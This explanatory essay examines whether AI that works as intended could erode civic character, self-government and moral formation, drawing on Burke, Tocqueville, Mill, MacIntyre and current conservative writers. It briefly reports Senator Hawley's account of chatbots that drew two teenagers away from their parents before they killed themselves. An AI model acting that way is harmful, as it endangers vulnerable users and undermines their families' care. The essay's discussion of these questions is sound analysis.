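# Whether AI that works as intended could damage a society's morals and civic character

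## What the claim means

Some political theorists and ethicists hold that AI which does exactly what people ask of it could still weaken the habits, traditions and institutions that a free society depends on, and some think this is the gravest danger AI poses. Most public argument about AI's dangers is instead about disastrous errors, people using AI as a weapon, and systems that their makers can no longer stop.

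Boyd illustrates the claim with an imagined church service in *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The sermon is well built and full of learned quotations, but the delivery feels forced. When a listener asks afterwards what was different, the pastor explains that the sermon came from the AI because it had been a busy week.

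The AI did what the pastor wanted and produced a competent sermon. If anything was lost, the loss was mostly the pastor's. Someone who spends the week working out what to tell a congregation has to think about his own life and theirs, and Boyd holds that such work shapes the speaker as much as the audience. One AI-written sermon does almost no harm, but ten years of them might leave the congregation with a different sort of pastor. The same concern would apply, and be harder to notice, if the delivery had not been forced and the sermon had moved everyone in the room. Boyd also grants that people who say AI makes them think and write better may be right, so the case leaves open whether using AI this way is harmful.

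### Four terms

*Technically successful AI* is AI that does what its makers and users intend, without serious accident, catastrophic misuse or escape from human control. The pastor's chatbot qualifies, and so would a far more capable system that ran a tax office well. A system can meet this definition whether or not its results are good for anyone else. Boyd describes a risk score that Louisiana has used since 2024 to decide which prisoners get a parole hearing. The algorithm is far simpler than a chatbot, and it does the job officials give it. It also kept Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of seventy with a clean disciplinary record, from getting a hearing.

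*Ordered liberty* is freedom under law, sustained by citizens who restrain themselves and by institutions that teach them to. *Moral foundations* are the shared beliefs, habits and institutions that lead people to honor their obligations to one another without being forced. (Psychologists also use this term for a theory of moral intuitions, which is a separate matter.) *Civic character* is citizens' settled disposition to judge for themselves, take responsibility, cooperate and take part in public life. A town where people return lost wallets and pay their debts unasked has sound moral foundations. A resident who reads the town budget, makes up her own mind and votes shows civic character. The two usually support each other, but people in a law-abiding, trusting town could still leave every public decision to others.

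### "Ordered liberty" from Burke to the Supreme Court

The link between freedom and self-restraint owes much of its modern form to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British statesman and critic of the French Revolution. In a letter to a young Frenchman, which Liberty Fund dates to 1789, Burke described the liberty he loved as "social freedom", which depends on everyone being equally restrained. In *A Letter from Mr. Burke, to a Member of the National Assembly* (1791), he argued that people are fit for civil liberty to the extent that they put "moral chains upon their own appetites". Society cannot exist unless something checks appetite, he reasoned, so the less people restrain themselves, the more they must be restrained from outside. On this view, a people that loses its self-control will eventually be policed more, whatever freedoms its constitution guarantees.

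Burke came close to the phrase "ordered liberty" in his *Appeal from the New to the Old Whigs* (1791; Project Gutenberg edition), where he denied that the French experiment could ever ripen into "an orderly and social freedom". Milligan and Ranney (2024), in *Search, Seizure, and Ordered Liberty*, find an earlier version in Charles I, who contrasted "well-ordered liberty" with licentiousness after a quarrel with Parliament. American politicians took up the idea in the 1920s. Bainbridge Colby, Woodrow Wilson's Secretary of State, spoke in 1920 of a liberty subject to law and to the common welfare, Calvin Coolidge gave a speech on ordered liberty in 1924, and Herbert Hoover used the phrase in his 1929 inaugural address. Later speakers, including Pope John Paul II, credited it to George Washington.

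The phrase "ordered liberty" entered US law through a murder case. A Connecticut jury found a man named Palko guilty in the second degree, and he was sentenced to life in prison. The state appealed, won a new trial, and this time obtained a death sentence. Palko objected that the state had put him in jeopardy twice for one offence. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to do that, and he argued that the Fourteenth Amendment extended the ban to the states. In *Palko v. Connecticut*, Cardozo (1937) wrote for the majority of the US Supreme Court that the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states only to those rights that are "implicit in the concept of ordered liberty". These included freedom of speech but not jury trial, which he thought a fair system of justice could manage without. The court ruled that Palko's claim also failed this test, and upheld his death sentence.

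Cardozo cited no source for this standard, according to Texas Bar Journal's *The Disorderly Origin of 'Ordered Liberty'* (2023), and in effect turned an old political phrase into a legal test, which the Court has continued to use. In 1949 the Court used the test to protect people in every state against arbitrary police searches. The majority in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision that ended the federal constitutional right to abortion, used the phrase ten times.

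Lawyers and moralists mean different things by "ordered liberty". Courts use the phrase to separate the rights a government must respect from those it may set aside, so the restraint falls on the state. Burke was concerned with restraint on citizens, which has to come from their own character. The argument about technically successful AI uses the phrase in Burke's sense. A pastor who has a chatbot write his sermons violates nobody's rights, so a judge applying Cardozo's test would find ordered liberty untouched, but someone with Burke's concerns might disagree. The legal test still relies on something similar to Burke's idea, because Cardozo looked for principles "rooted in the traditions and conscience of our people", and courts cannot create traditions or conscience.

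### The argument in premises

The German constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde stated the underlying idea in a 1964 lecture, which Hungarian Conservative's *'Theologians' on Modern Politics* describes. Michaels (2018), in *Böckenförde Theorem and Burqa Ban*, translates it as "The liberal, secularized state draws its life from preconditions it cannot itself guarantee."

The first part of the dictum is that a liberal state depends on its citizens' inner restraint. It leaves people free to do many things that would ruin it if everybody did them, such as cheating as far as the law allows or voting for a would-be tyrant, and it survives because most people, for reasons of their own, hold back. The second part is that the state cannot guarantee this restraint. If it fails, the government can try to supply it by law and command, but a government that dictates its citizens' moral convictions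 is no longer liberal. Böckenförde thought a desperate state might try anyway, and compared the result to grains of sand in a clenched fist.

People often read more into the dictum than it contains. Michaels explains that Böckenförde thought the state could foster the conditions in which the preconditions grow, above all through education and the media. The argument also does not need religion. Böckenförde at first had Christianity in mind, since he wanted to persuade German Catholics that the young Federal Republic needed what they could bring to it, but by 2007 he believed that a general culture could serve the same purpose. This makes the dictum more useful for an argument about AI, because a secular reader can accept it and because AI can now teach and make culture.

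With Böckenförde's thought as its first step, the argument runs:

1. A free society depends on moral resources, such as self-restraint, trust and honest dealing, that its government cannot produce by force.
2. People keep these resources up by practising them, and hand them on to other people.
3. Technically successful AI takes over much of that practice, and some of the handing on.
4. Therefore technically successful AI can erode the moral resources on which a free society depends.

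Boyd states the second premise, which is an old one, as "You are what you repeatedly do", and lists it among his council's starting assumptions. To explain how a society passes on its way of life, he draws on Paul Connerton, a writer on social memory, who argued that this happens through monuments, ceremonies and shared bodily practices, and that text alone is not enough. If that is right, a society could have a perfect digital record of a tradition and still have a generation that no longer knows how to live by it.

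The argument depends most on its third premise, which is a factual claim. Boyd supports it by pointing to small decisions. Each time a tired person wonders whether to use AI, the benefit is plain and the harm is close to nothing, so she uses it, and the harm appears only when many such decisions add up. But the effect depends largely on which tasks people hand over. A pastor who lets AI do the parish accounts may have more time for the sermon. For the premise to hold, people have to give up the practices that form their character as well as the drudgery that doesn't, and do so on a large scale.

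Even then, the conclusion is only that AI *can* do this damage. Conti, a teacher of political philosophy, goes further in Compact, an American magazine. He argues that moral and cultural harm would follow even if someone could guarantee the safety of AI, and that we can already be confident of "a less free society, a less virtuous people, and a degraded culture". Showing that AI *will* do this damage requires the further premise that no new practices will replace the old ones. Past technologies did leave room for replacements. Conti answers that those technologies made particular material tasks more efficient, whereas AI's makers expect it to surpass people at creative and intellectual work in general. That is a reason to doubt the comparison with past technologies, but it doesn't show that new practices won't develop. Boyd is more cautious. He holds that different kinds of AI incline people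 towards living well or away from it, and the premises support this view better than Conti's.

### Whether this is the deepest risk

People who make this argument often also claim that moral erosion is the deepest risk AI poses, deeper than accidents, weapons or rebellion. That does not follow from the premises, which show how a harm could come about but do not compare it with other harms.

Someone can accept every step above and still put human extinction at the top of the list, on the ground that a society might recover from weakened morals but not from extinction. Conti combines the two concerns in his essay. He holds that AI will destroy the American way of life even if it does not end life on earth, and he also wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. To rank moral erosion first, a writer has to add claims about how likely it is, how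 far people could reverse it, and how much a society's survival is worth if its members have lost what made their life together good.

### The objection from alignment

A quick way to dismiss the claim is to say that any AI that did this damage would be misaligned. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what certain people intend or value. People value their free institutions and decency in their neighbours, so an AI that weakened these would not match what people value. The supposed danger of successful AI would then be another alignment failure for engineers to fix.

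The problem is that the "certain people" are, in practice, the person making a request and the company that sets limits on the answer. A system can satisfy each of its users and still harm something they share that none of them thought to mention.

Boyd's example is a good test case because the AI in it does so much good. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind undergraduate at the University of Notre Dame, has written that AI gave her independence. With delivery robots, she doesn't have to rely on "the kindness of friends or strangers" for every meal. ChatGPT sets her practice problems in a form that her screen reader can handle, which got her through required courses in mathematics and science. An app describes whatever she points her phone at. Boyd thinks many people would find it churlish to object, and he is surely right. He hesitates only because, if machines meet every need of this kind, other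 people get less practice in helping, and a society may come to prize self-reliance and think less of kindness.

Simon's case shows that robots can serve one person very well while everyone loses something. The robots do what Simon wants, but nobody asked them to maintain the habit of kindness on campus, and measuring how well they serve her would not reveal its decline. The case is not evidence that such a decline has happened, and Simon still goes out to eat with her friends.

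A defender of the objection can widen the definition, so that an AI counts as aligned only if it also respects everything a society values in common over the long run. Aligned AI then does no such damage by definition. But one could still doubt whether anyone will build AI that meets such a demanding definition, or could tell beforehand that they had. Somebody would also have to decide which common values count. If a government decided, and ordered companies to build systems that keep citizens virtuous, it would be trying to guarantee by command the moral conditions it depends on, which Böckenförde warned against.

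The objection is partly right, because if the harm depends on how people design and use these systems, it is not inevitable. OpenAI's "study mode", which Boyd mentions, has ChatGPT ask a student guiding questions instead of giving the answer. A design like that could preserve some of the practice that, according to the argument, AI removes.

### Where the writers part

People who accept the argument tend to stress one of two dangers. Some fear for self-government, because citizens may stop managing their own affairs if machines look after them well. Others fear for character, and for the churches, schools and families that shape it. Some critics of both views think loss of control matters more, whether it comes suddenly or through a slow decline of human influence. Other critics expect free societies to adapt or even benefit, partly because good institutions can manage with imperfect citizens.

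People disagree about this claim on four points. The first is whether earlier technologies weakened civic life or people found new ways to practise the old habits. The second is how AI affects its users, and in particular whether people who rely on it judge and behave worse. The third is whether AI might dissolve traditions or fix them in place so firmly that later generations cannot revise them. The fourth is how to weigh slow cultural damage against a catastrophe that may never come, which two people could disagree about even if they agreed on all the evidence.

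## The case that AI endangers self-government

The fear that people could lose their freedom to something that looks after them well is nearly two centuries old. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, and the English philosopher John Stuart Mill both developed it in detail as an argument about governments. Writers who now make the political case against AI take much of their reasoning from these two, so the strength of that case depends heavily on how well an argument about rulers applies to machines.

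### Tocqueville's gentle master

Tocqueville had once expected democracies to fall under the sort of oppression seen in the ancient world, but by the end of the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), five more years of thought had changed his mind. The Roman emperors could rob or kill whomever they liked, but they reached few people and left daily life mostly alone. A despotism over modern equals would reach everyone, in small matters, and would "degrade men without tormenting them". Tocqueville thought the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit, and said he could not find a new word for it. Later readers called it *soft despotism*, a mild, caring power that manages people's lives until they lose the habit of governing themselves.

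Tocqueville's reasoning starts from equality. People who inherit no rank also inherit no allies, and they withdraw into a circle of family and friends. Alone and weak, they look to the one power above them all. It keeps them safe, foresees their needs and manages their business, and each service leaves them fewer decisions to make for themselves. Exercising one's own will becomes "less useful and less frequent", and people gradually lose the ability to do it. Tocqueville observes that a parent also manages a child's life, but does so to prepare the child for adulthood, whereas this power keeps people "in perpetual childhood".

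Tocqueville did not think elections would cure this. People vote only briefly every few years, and those who have given up running their own affairs are unlikely to choose good rulers. He was inclined to think freedom more necessary in small things than in great ones, if people could be sure of having one without the other. People ordered to obey on a large matter at least notice that they are obeying, while daily direction in small matters wears them down without ever provoking them to resist. This part of his argument fits chatbots best. A woman who asks a chatbot what to cook, how to answer her sister and whether to complain to the landlord gives up nothing worth defending on any of those occasions.

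Tocqueville also cared who the guardian was. People who obey a government they elected can tell themselves that they are obeying their own will, and he thought the worst arrangement would be to give the same concentrated powers to an unaccountable person or body. The companies that make chatbots are unelected, but they cannot command anyone, and customers can stop using their products.

### Mill's good despot

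In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacked a common saying of his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. For the sake of argument, he granted that the despot would make good laws, appoint the best people and spread the taxes fairly. He even granted that the despot would see everything and have the "superhuman mental activity" this would require, and asked only what would become of the people under such a ruler.

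Mill argues that the minds of people with no say in government would suffer, because hardly anyone takes the trouble to think when thinking changes nothing. They would stay sharp about their own trades and households, and a few scholars would carry on with science, but most people would understand public questions only superficially, as someone who has never handled a tool understands a craft. Their feelings would also shrink, because "the food of feeling is action", and someone with nothing to do for his country will not care for it. Even religion would narrow to each believer's private salvation.

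Mill thought that if the despot tried to avoid this by allowing a free press and letting towns run themselves, the arrangement would not last. Public opinion would revive and sooner or later turn against the ruler, who would have to either give way, and so become a constitutional king, or crush the opposition. Until then people would hold their freedom "on sufferance". He concluded that in a country "at all advanced in civilisation" a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more. He thought Augustus's mild rule had left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

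The claim that AI would govern better than politicians does not answer Mill, because he granted better government at the start. But not all of his premises apply to AI. He assumed a ruler whom it is a crime to disobey, and he explained people's apathy by the fact that their opinions had no effect. A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure still has a vote that counts as much as before. Mill's argument therefore applies mainly to AI that runs public administration, where citizens might find that their views made no difference, while Tocqueville's applies to AI that people consult by choice.

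### Conti's case against AI

Gregory Conti of Princeton applied both thinkers' ideas to AI in his July 2026 Compact essay. He quotes the end of Mill's *On Liberty*, which warns against a state that dwarfs its citizens, and suggests replacing "state" with "technology". The essay mixes several arguments, some stronger than others.

One argument is that AI could weaken citizens' bargaining power with their government. Governments grant rights partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and, in wartime, fight. If machines do the work and the fighting, a government that ignores its citizens risks much less. Conti compares this to the "resource curse", the theory that plentiful natural resources can keep a country from becoming democratic because the state can live off them instead of taxing a productive population. With AI, either AI companies would rule directly or the state would get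 more money from them than from everybody else. "If citizens no longer have economic or military value," Conti writes, "they will become subjects." The rulers would also have better means of control, since Conti expects AI to recognise the same writer across platforms and end anonymous speech.

This is probably the most serious argument in the essay, and it has little to do with character. Citizens could be as public-spirited as ever and still find that nobody had to listen to them. People who write about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, have a similar worry. But Conti offers the resource curse as an analogy without citing research on it, and the theory as he describes it is about countries that fail to become democratic. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. A critic could add that retired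 people keep their votes, and use them effectively, without working or fighting. The best reply is that pensioners live among people whom the state still needs, and no country has yet tried to run a democracy while needing almost none of its citizens.

Self-government also requires some ability to plan, which Conti thinks AI is already taking away. Drawing on a speech by Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, he describes young people who cannot tell whether their studies will be useful and older people who no longer know what to advise them. Burke accused the French Revolution of breaking the chain between generations, so that men would become "little better than the flies of summer", and Conti fears the same break. He argues that choosing without any idea of what lies ahead is not freedom, so a democracy that values freedom must prevent abrupt technological change.

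That last step is too strong, because ignorance makes a choice harder but doesn't make it forced. Many emigrants have sailed for countries they knew almost nothing about, but they still chose to go, unlike the people whom slave traders carried across the same ocean. The observation about advice is better. Much of what older people teach the young is how to make a living, and if they stop trusting their own advice on that, they may stop giving other advice too.

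Conti also denies that people are adopting AI voluntarily, drawing on the legal scholar David Singh Grewal. *Network Power and Globalization* (Grewal 2003) studies standards, the shared conventions that let people deal with one another, such as a language or a set of trade rules. A standard becomes more valuable as more people use it. Eventually those who hold out lose touch with everyone else, and rival standards die off. Grewal calls this "network power" and describes many of the resulting choices as "only formally free". For example, someone who learns English to keep a job has chosen to learn it, but had no workable alternative.

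Conti's example is the smartphone. Fifteen years ago, he writes, only a third of American mobile phone owners had one. Many jobs and universities now make it almost impossible to do without one, if only because people need it to log in, though Congress never passed a law on the matter. He suspects that most people would prefer that smartphones had never existed. He expects that people will likewise find it hard to keep driving themselves once self-driving cars are clearly safer and insurers raise rates for human drivers. In his own profession, he says, so many students cheat with AI that setting essays has already become pointless, so a student who would gladly write one can no longer have a specialist read it.

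Network power explains only part of this. People gain from English because others speak it, but they can gain from a chatbot whether or not anyone else uses it. An office worker who would rather not use one feels pressure because her colleagues get more work done, which is ordinary competition. The student's case is different because other students' cheating has destroyed something she wanted. Still, people can end up in a situation few of them would have chosen, and telling them that nobody makes them use AI is a poor answer. Grewal drew a milder lesson than Conti. In a 2008 interview, Policy Innovations' *Networks Power Globalization*, he said that people can set a standard openly and deliberately instead of drifting into one. Conti thinks it more likely that either everyone will have to use AI or nobody will.

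The argument closest to Tocqueville concerns questions that people have to settle for themselves. Conti is troubled by students who rely on chatbots for more than facts, asking them, for example, whether equality is more important than liberty and how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Such questions have several plausible answers, and he thinks each person has to find out which one convinces them. He calls asking a machine "moral surrender". This endangers self-government because an election is supposed to collect citizens' judgments, and a citizen who has handed over her judgment has none of her own to contribute.

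People have always borrowed such answers from parties, priests and newspapers. In *Everyone a Darcy*, a reply to a related article by Conti, the blogger barlowjon points out that easy answers tempted people long before AI. He would accept that AI makes virtue harder, but he thinks Conti should ask how to form people who can resist the temptation instead of trying to remove it. That is fair, although a newspaper could not answer whatever question a reader had. Conti's evidence is what he has seen and heard as a teacher, and experiments are needed to test whether AI users in general judge less for themselves.

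Conti also expects AI to make people "more alike than ever, but also more alone." A chatbot's answers tend towards what people usually say, so opinions and prose styles converge. But it can also write each person a novel to his own taste, so no two people read the same book. Tocqueville feared this combination because isolated people cannot easily act together, even when they agree.

*Greatness and the Machine*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists, illustrates the concern with a fictional journalist, Elena. She starts by having an AI assistant summarise long documents. It works well, her editor is delighted, and soon she uses it by default. Her rivals ask the same assistant and get the same consensus, so nobody writes the story that would have challenged it. Tocqueville worried separately about a state that manages what people do and a public opinion that governs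 what they think. An assistant like Elena's could do some of both while she feels more independent than ever. A real journalist, though, might notice that all her rivals had the same story and look for a different one.

### Today's chatbots and far stronger AI

Conti insists that there are good reasons to oppose AI as it is now. His claims about students' judgment, lost essays, uniform prose and doubt over whether a human wrote a given text concern chatbots that people already use, and researchers can test most of these claims. The pressure to adopt AI has also begun, though he thinks it has a long way to go. The loss of bargaining power, however, depends on machines that can replace most workers and soldiers, and so does his prediction that capitalism will end because people will live on government payments instead of wages.

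The break between generations is unusual because it requires only that people *expect* such machines. A nineteen-year-old who can't decide whether to train as a translator has the same problem even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

The harms that only stronger AI could cause are the most serious and the hardest to repair. A university that can no longer trust essays can hold more oral exams, but it's much less clear what citizens could do about a government that no longer needed them, since they would have lost their usual means of putting pressure on it.

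### Hawley and the covenant

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, raises a similar alarm, drawing on American religious history. He gave the keynote at a gala for American Compass, a conservative think tank, in June 2026, and the magazine First Things ran an essay version, *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*. Hawley begins with the Puritans who crossed the Atlantic on the *Arbella* in 1630 and, in his telling, founded America by swearing a covenant with God. Their leader, John Winthrop, distinguished the liberty to do whatever one pleases, which he said makes people worse than beasts, from a liberty "to that only which is good, just, and honest". Hawley calls the first license and the second moral liberty. Moral liberty is close to Burke's idea of freedom under restraint, with God as the source of the restraint.

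Hawley claims that Americans have repeatedly shaped their economy to fit this covenant. Lincoln's Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160 acres to any citizen who would work the land, so that the West would not belong to a landed gentry. Samuel Gompers and the early labour movement won the eight-hour day by insisting that a man is not a machine. For the same reason, Hawley rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as an answer to lost jobs. He thinks it would degrade the people it was meant to help.

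Hawley's argument is less clear about what AI itself does. In the essay he calls it a tool that is "not inherently anything". In the speech, as Senator Josh Hawley's office reports it, he says AI left to itself "will not choose moral liberty. It will choose the appetite." Since a tool cannot choose, he most likely means that the companies will choose profit and power if nobody governs them. The rest of the essay supports that reading. He compares the companies' leaders to the early twentieth-century writers who wanted experts to run the economy because they thought ordinary citizens could not, and he calls the result "the administrative state, now venture-backed". So his main concern is who decides, while Conti is more concerned with what using AI does to people and doubts that taking control of it away from the companies would help much.

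Hawley's strongest example is Festus, a Missouri town of 12,000 people whose council was preparing to approve a $6 billion data centre. Hundreds of residents came to the meeting and nearly forty spoke, but the council approved the project anyway. A week later, voters removed every incumbent up for re-election. Hawley takes this as proof that Americans still make such choices for themselves. He has a point, because people who turn out by the hundred over water and electricity have not yet lost the habit of self-government. But they were resisting a data centre, which is much easier to notice than a slow change in their own judgment.

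He also describes two teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots that, by his account, drew them away from their parents. If the accounts are right, these cases are terrible failures of AI and a reason to protect children. They are weaker evidence about AI that works as intended, which this argument has to be about.

### Reject, restrict or steer

Conservatives who share these fears recommend very different things. Conti wants to reject human-like AI, chiefly chatbots that imitate human conversation, feeling and personality. He would limit its spread through civil society and end the pursuit of superintelligence. He calls for "rejection, not regulatory fiddling". He argues that conservatives have never trusted regulators, so they cannot consistently let a dangerous technology advance and hope to regulate it later. He cites human cloning as a technology that societies have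 mostly declined to use. But cloning had few customers, and keeping chatbots from people who already rely on them would take a strong and intrusive state, run by officials whom conservatives distrust.

Hawley would restrict AI according to what it does. He wants AI to assist commercial drivers but not replace them, and he would keep it out of work that he thinks only a human should do, such as dispensing medicine, counselling people and arguing in court. He would give workers rights over the AI their employers use, and he backs a bill against AI companions for children. His proposals would still allow human-like AI in most other uses.

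A third group wants to direct AI towards traditional ends. *A Conservative Approach to AGI*, published in the conservative Claremont Institute's journal The American Mind, recommends stewardship, which means building AI that supports human judgment and work, leaving as many decisions as possible to smaller bodies, and declining to build some capabilities at all. In the same journal, *Nehemiah's Republic* calls the abdication of judgment "the greatest danger AI poses to citizens in a republic", which is also Conti's fear. It argues that citizens should strengthen the state against the AI companies and use AI to strengthen families, for example by cutting the waste that raises the cost of housing and food. In WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn of American Compass explains how a conservative can take this position. One can condemn a business model, or the ideology of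 the people who run the companies, without condemning the technology, so long as politics can still direct it.

The Cosmos Institute trusts designers more than law, because it thinks laws can do little for people who have lost the habit of governing themselves. It wants tools that keep some tasks difficult when the effort would strengthen the user. But customers may not want such tools, and companies that sell them have to compete with companies that sell more convenient ones.

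Others on the right reject this. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a camp around investors such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen that sees AI as a race with China and believes any hesitation could lose it. Pethokoukis (2026) replies directly to Conti in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, arguing that conservatism does not conflict with progress in AI.

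Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more divided. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* quotes him as saying that AI may one day do enough of the state's work to make new forms of civilisation possible. This prospect intrigues him as a classical liberal and frightens him as a conservative. Classical liberals want less government, and government by AI might look like less government, but the people under it could be in much the same position as the subjects of Mill's good despot.

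### Does the argument prove too much?

Tocqueville's description of a power that provides for people's security and foresees their needs sounds a lot like a modern welfare state, and libertarianism.org reprints the chapter, *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, as a warning against "a nurturing government". *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* (Halikias 2025) shows that he feared this impersonal control not only from the state but also from markets and public opinion. *Big Tech and the Challenge of Self-Government* (Crawford 2024), which predates the present debate about AI, uses Tocqueville's phrase about tutelary power to describe life under Google, Facebook and X.

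This is a problem for the argument because Americans have lived with big markets for more than a century, with social insurance for most of that time, and with smartphones for nearly two decades. If all of these destroy the capacity for self-rule, Americans should have lost it by now, leaving little for AI to destroy. If they still have it, either being looked after does less damage than Tocqueville feared or people find ways to make up for the damage.

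Defenders can answer that the damage comes in degrees. Tocqueville himself called it "necessary and desirable" that a democratic government should be active and powerful, and wanted only to keep it from abusing its strength. On this view, the damage any form of help does depends on how much it decides for people. A pension pays a retired man's bills and leaves him to run his own life. A map on his phone chooses his route, which hardly matters to a republic, but an assistant that tells him what to think of the new sales tax takes over a judgment that does matter. This is a good answer, but it greatly narrows the case against AI, because most of what people ask of AI is more like the map.

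Conti can defend markets in a similar way. He reminds conservatives that early champions of commerce, such as Adam Smith, praised it because they thought it made people honest, reliable and independent. A market makes people strive in a way that a machine that supplies everything does not. Tocqueville was less hopeful and, as Halikias notes, feared that industry would produce a permanent class of workers under a "manufacturing aristocracy". Anyone who uses him against AI therefore has to accept that he also harshly criticized the alternative, industrial work.

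Cosmos Institute considers the objection that teachers, parents and traditions also shape our judgment before we can use it. It replies that a good teacher prepares students to set their own questions eventually, whereas a tutelary power lets people depend on it forever. By this test, an AI tutor could be harmless, but an AI companion designed to keep people talking would not be. The test is too broad as it stands, because people need plumbers and surgeons all their lives and nobody thinks less of them as citizens for it. It works only for the abilities that citizenship requires, and somebody would have to identify them.

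### Whose self-government?

In *Everyone a Darcy*, barlowjon cites Jane Austen's Mr. Darcy as proof that a person can lead a full and responsible life without a job. Darcy has no profession, yet he looks after his land, his dependants and the local courts. The example is a good reply to the idea that people without work must become passive. But Darcy could live that way because his tenants paid him rent, and they did not serve as magistrates themselves.

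The same objection applies to much of this tradition. Halikias restricts his account of Tocqueville to free white men, the people to whom the American language of equality most clearly applied, and reports that scholars still disagree about how well Tocqueville understood the slavery around him. Mill's opposition to good despotism did not extend to everyone. He described "an Oriental people" as stagnant, and he spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India without Indians' consent. Hawley says that Americans have lived by moral liberty "from the first", but the Homestead Act gave away land that Native Americans had lived on. If the self-government that AI threatens belonged to a minority, the loss may be smaller than these writers suppose.

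Hawley has the most trouble with this because he wants Americans to renew an inheritance, so his case depends on whether that inheritance was what he says it was. Tocqueville's case doesn't depend on a golden age. He thought anyone who tried to base freedom on aristocratic privilege would fail, and he admitted that aristocracy had often sacrificed the many to the few. His remedies, meant for a society of equals, included local bodies of private citizens, elected officials, voluntary associations, a free press and strong courts. He also defended formal procedures, which slow the powerful down and give the weak time to assess their situation.

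A defender can go further and say that the history of exclusion supports the argument. Slaveholders often claimed to take good care of the people they owned, and husbands and colonial governors said similar things. The people under their control wanted to govern themselves, not just to be looked after, and many who won the vote had to fight for it. Far more people share in self-government now than in Tocqueville's day, so more would lose if it declined.

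The history also gives some support to Conti's point about bargaining power. Excluded people often won their rights when somebody needed them. Hawley says the argument for the eight-hour day was theological, and perhaps it was, but the workers who made that argument could also go on strike, and the mills could not run without them.

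## The case that AI weakens the formation of character

The moral case against AI concerns how people develop virtues such as honesty and patience. Its defenders call this process *formation*, the shaping of a person's character by repeated practice, example and relationships. They fear that AI will take over some of the activities that used to form people's character. This worry would apply even in a country that had never held an election.

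### Learning by doing

Most versions of the case start from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argued that people become just or brave by doing just or brave things, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. He compared people who hope to become good by discussing goodness to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then ignore the prescription.

The philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, uses honesty to explain why practice matters. Beginners need an honest person to show them how to tell the truth. Later they see the point of it for themselves, and with more practice they learn whom to tell, when, and how much. A doctor delivering bad news needs this judgment, and no rule can provide it. Aristotle called it *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

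Skill alone doesn't make anyone virtuous. A con man, for example, may understand other people's feelings perfectly. Vallor quotes Aristotle's further conditions, that a person must choose the act for its own sake and do it from a firm character. But someone who means well and lacks the skill will also fail, so anything that stops people from learning the skill also stops them from developing the virtue.

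Suppose a man owes a condolence letter to a neighbour whose husband has died. To write it, he has to remember the husband, guess what she would want to hear, and decide whether to mention an old quarrel. This takes an hour, much of it unpleasant. If a chatbot writes the letter, he skips that work. Writing such letters himself throughout his life will probably make him better at noticing grief. If he stops, he may slowly lose that ability, and if he never starts, he may not develop it at all.

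The media ethicist Charles Ess, who expects AI to deprive people of chances to acquire and practise virtues, calls the last case "no-skilling". It may matter more than deskilling. An adult who learned to write such letters before chatbots existed can notice that she has got worse and start practising again, but a teenager who never learned has no earlier skill to compare with or recover. Researchers who study only today's adults could therefore underestimate the harm.

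Most people also acquire virtues without trying to. A teacher who wants to teach well prepares her classes, listens to the shy children and marks fairly, and over the years she becomes more conscientious. If a machine taught better than she did, she would lose her reason for doing all this. Advising her to practise fairness for its own sake would be a poor substitute, since she never set out to practise it.

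### MacIntyre's chess player

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained what people miss when they get a result without the work. He imagined teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn, by offering the child candy for playing and more candy for winning. As long as the child plays only for candy, it makes sense to cheat whenever nobody is looking. But MacIntyre hoped the child would come to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess demands. After that, a child who cheated would deprive only himself of what he enjoys about the game.

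MacIntyre called the candy an *external* good, like money and status, because people can get such things in many ways. The particular pleasures and excellences of chess are *internal* goods, which people can get only by playing chess or something very like it. He used the word *practice* for a complex cooperative activity, such as farming, architecture or physics, that has internal goods and its own standards of excellence. Virtues are the qualities people need to obtain those goods. A physicist, for example, has to be honest enough to report a result that disproves her theory.

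AI can supply many external goods without the practice. A student can use it to get a grade in history without learning any. Boyd finds a similar contrast between Mark Zuckerberg and Frederick Douglass. Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "cognitive disadvantage". Douglass told an audience in Manassas in 1894 that to deny people education was to deny them the means of freedom. Glasses that supplied the answers would serve Zuckerberg's purpose well but do little for Douglass's, because Douglass thought education developed the person who received it.

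Chess is also good evidence against despair. Programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still play each other because they want something from the game that a program cannot get for them. If internal goods are as attractive as MacIntyre thought, we can expect people to keep up their other practices too.

But MacIntyre's child started playing chess for the candy. Few people love a practice at first. They start for a grade, a wage or a parent's approval, and some continue because they come to value the practice itself. If AI lets people get those rewards without the practice, it removes the usual reason to start, and many people may never do it long enough to discover what else it offers. This danger is more plausible than adults abandoning work they love.

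The philosopher Jennifer Frey's experience fits this. According to Boyd, she found that students in her Honors College at the University of Tulsa almost never cheated with AI, because they had come to see their humanity as at stake in their education. These honours students had presumably wanted that kind of education to begin with, and the university later shut the programme down. Still, she seems to have shown that students can have access to AI and not want to use it as a shortcut.

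### Vallor on moral deskilling

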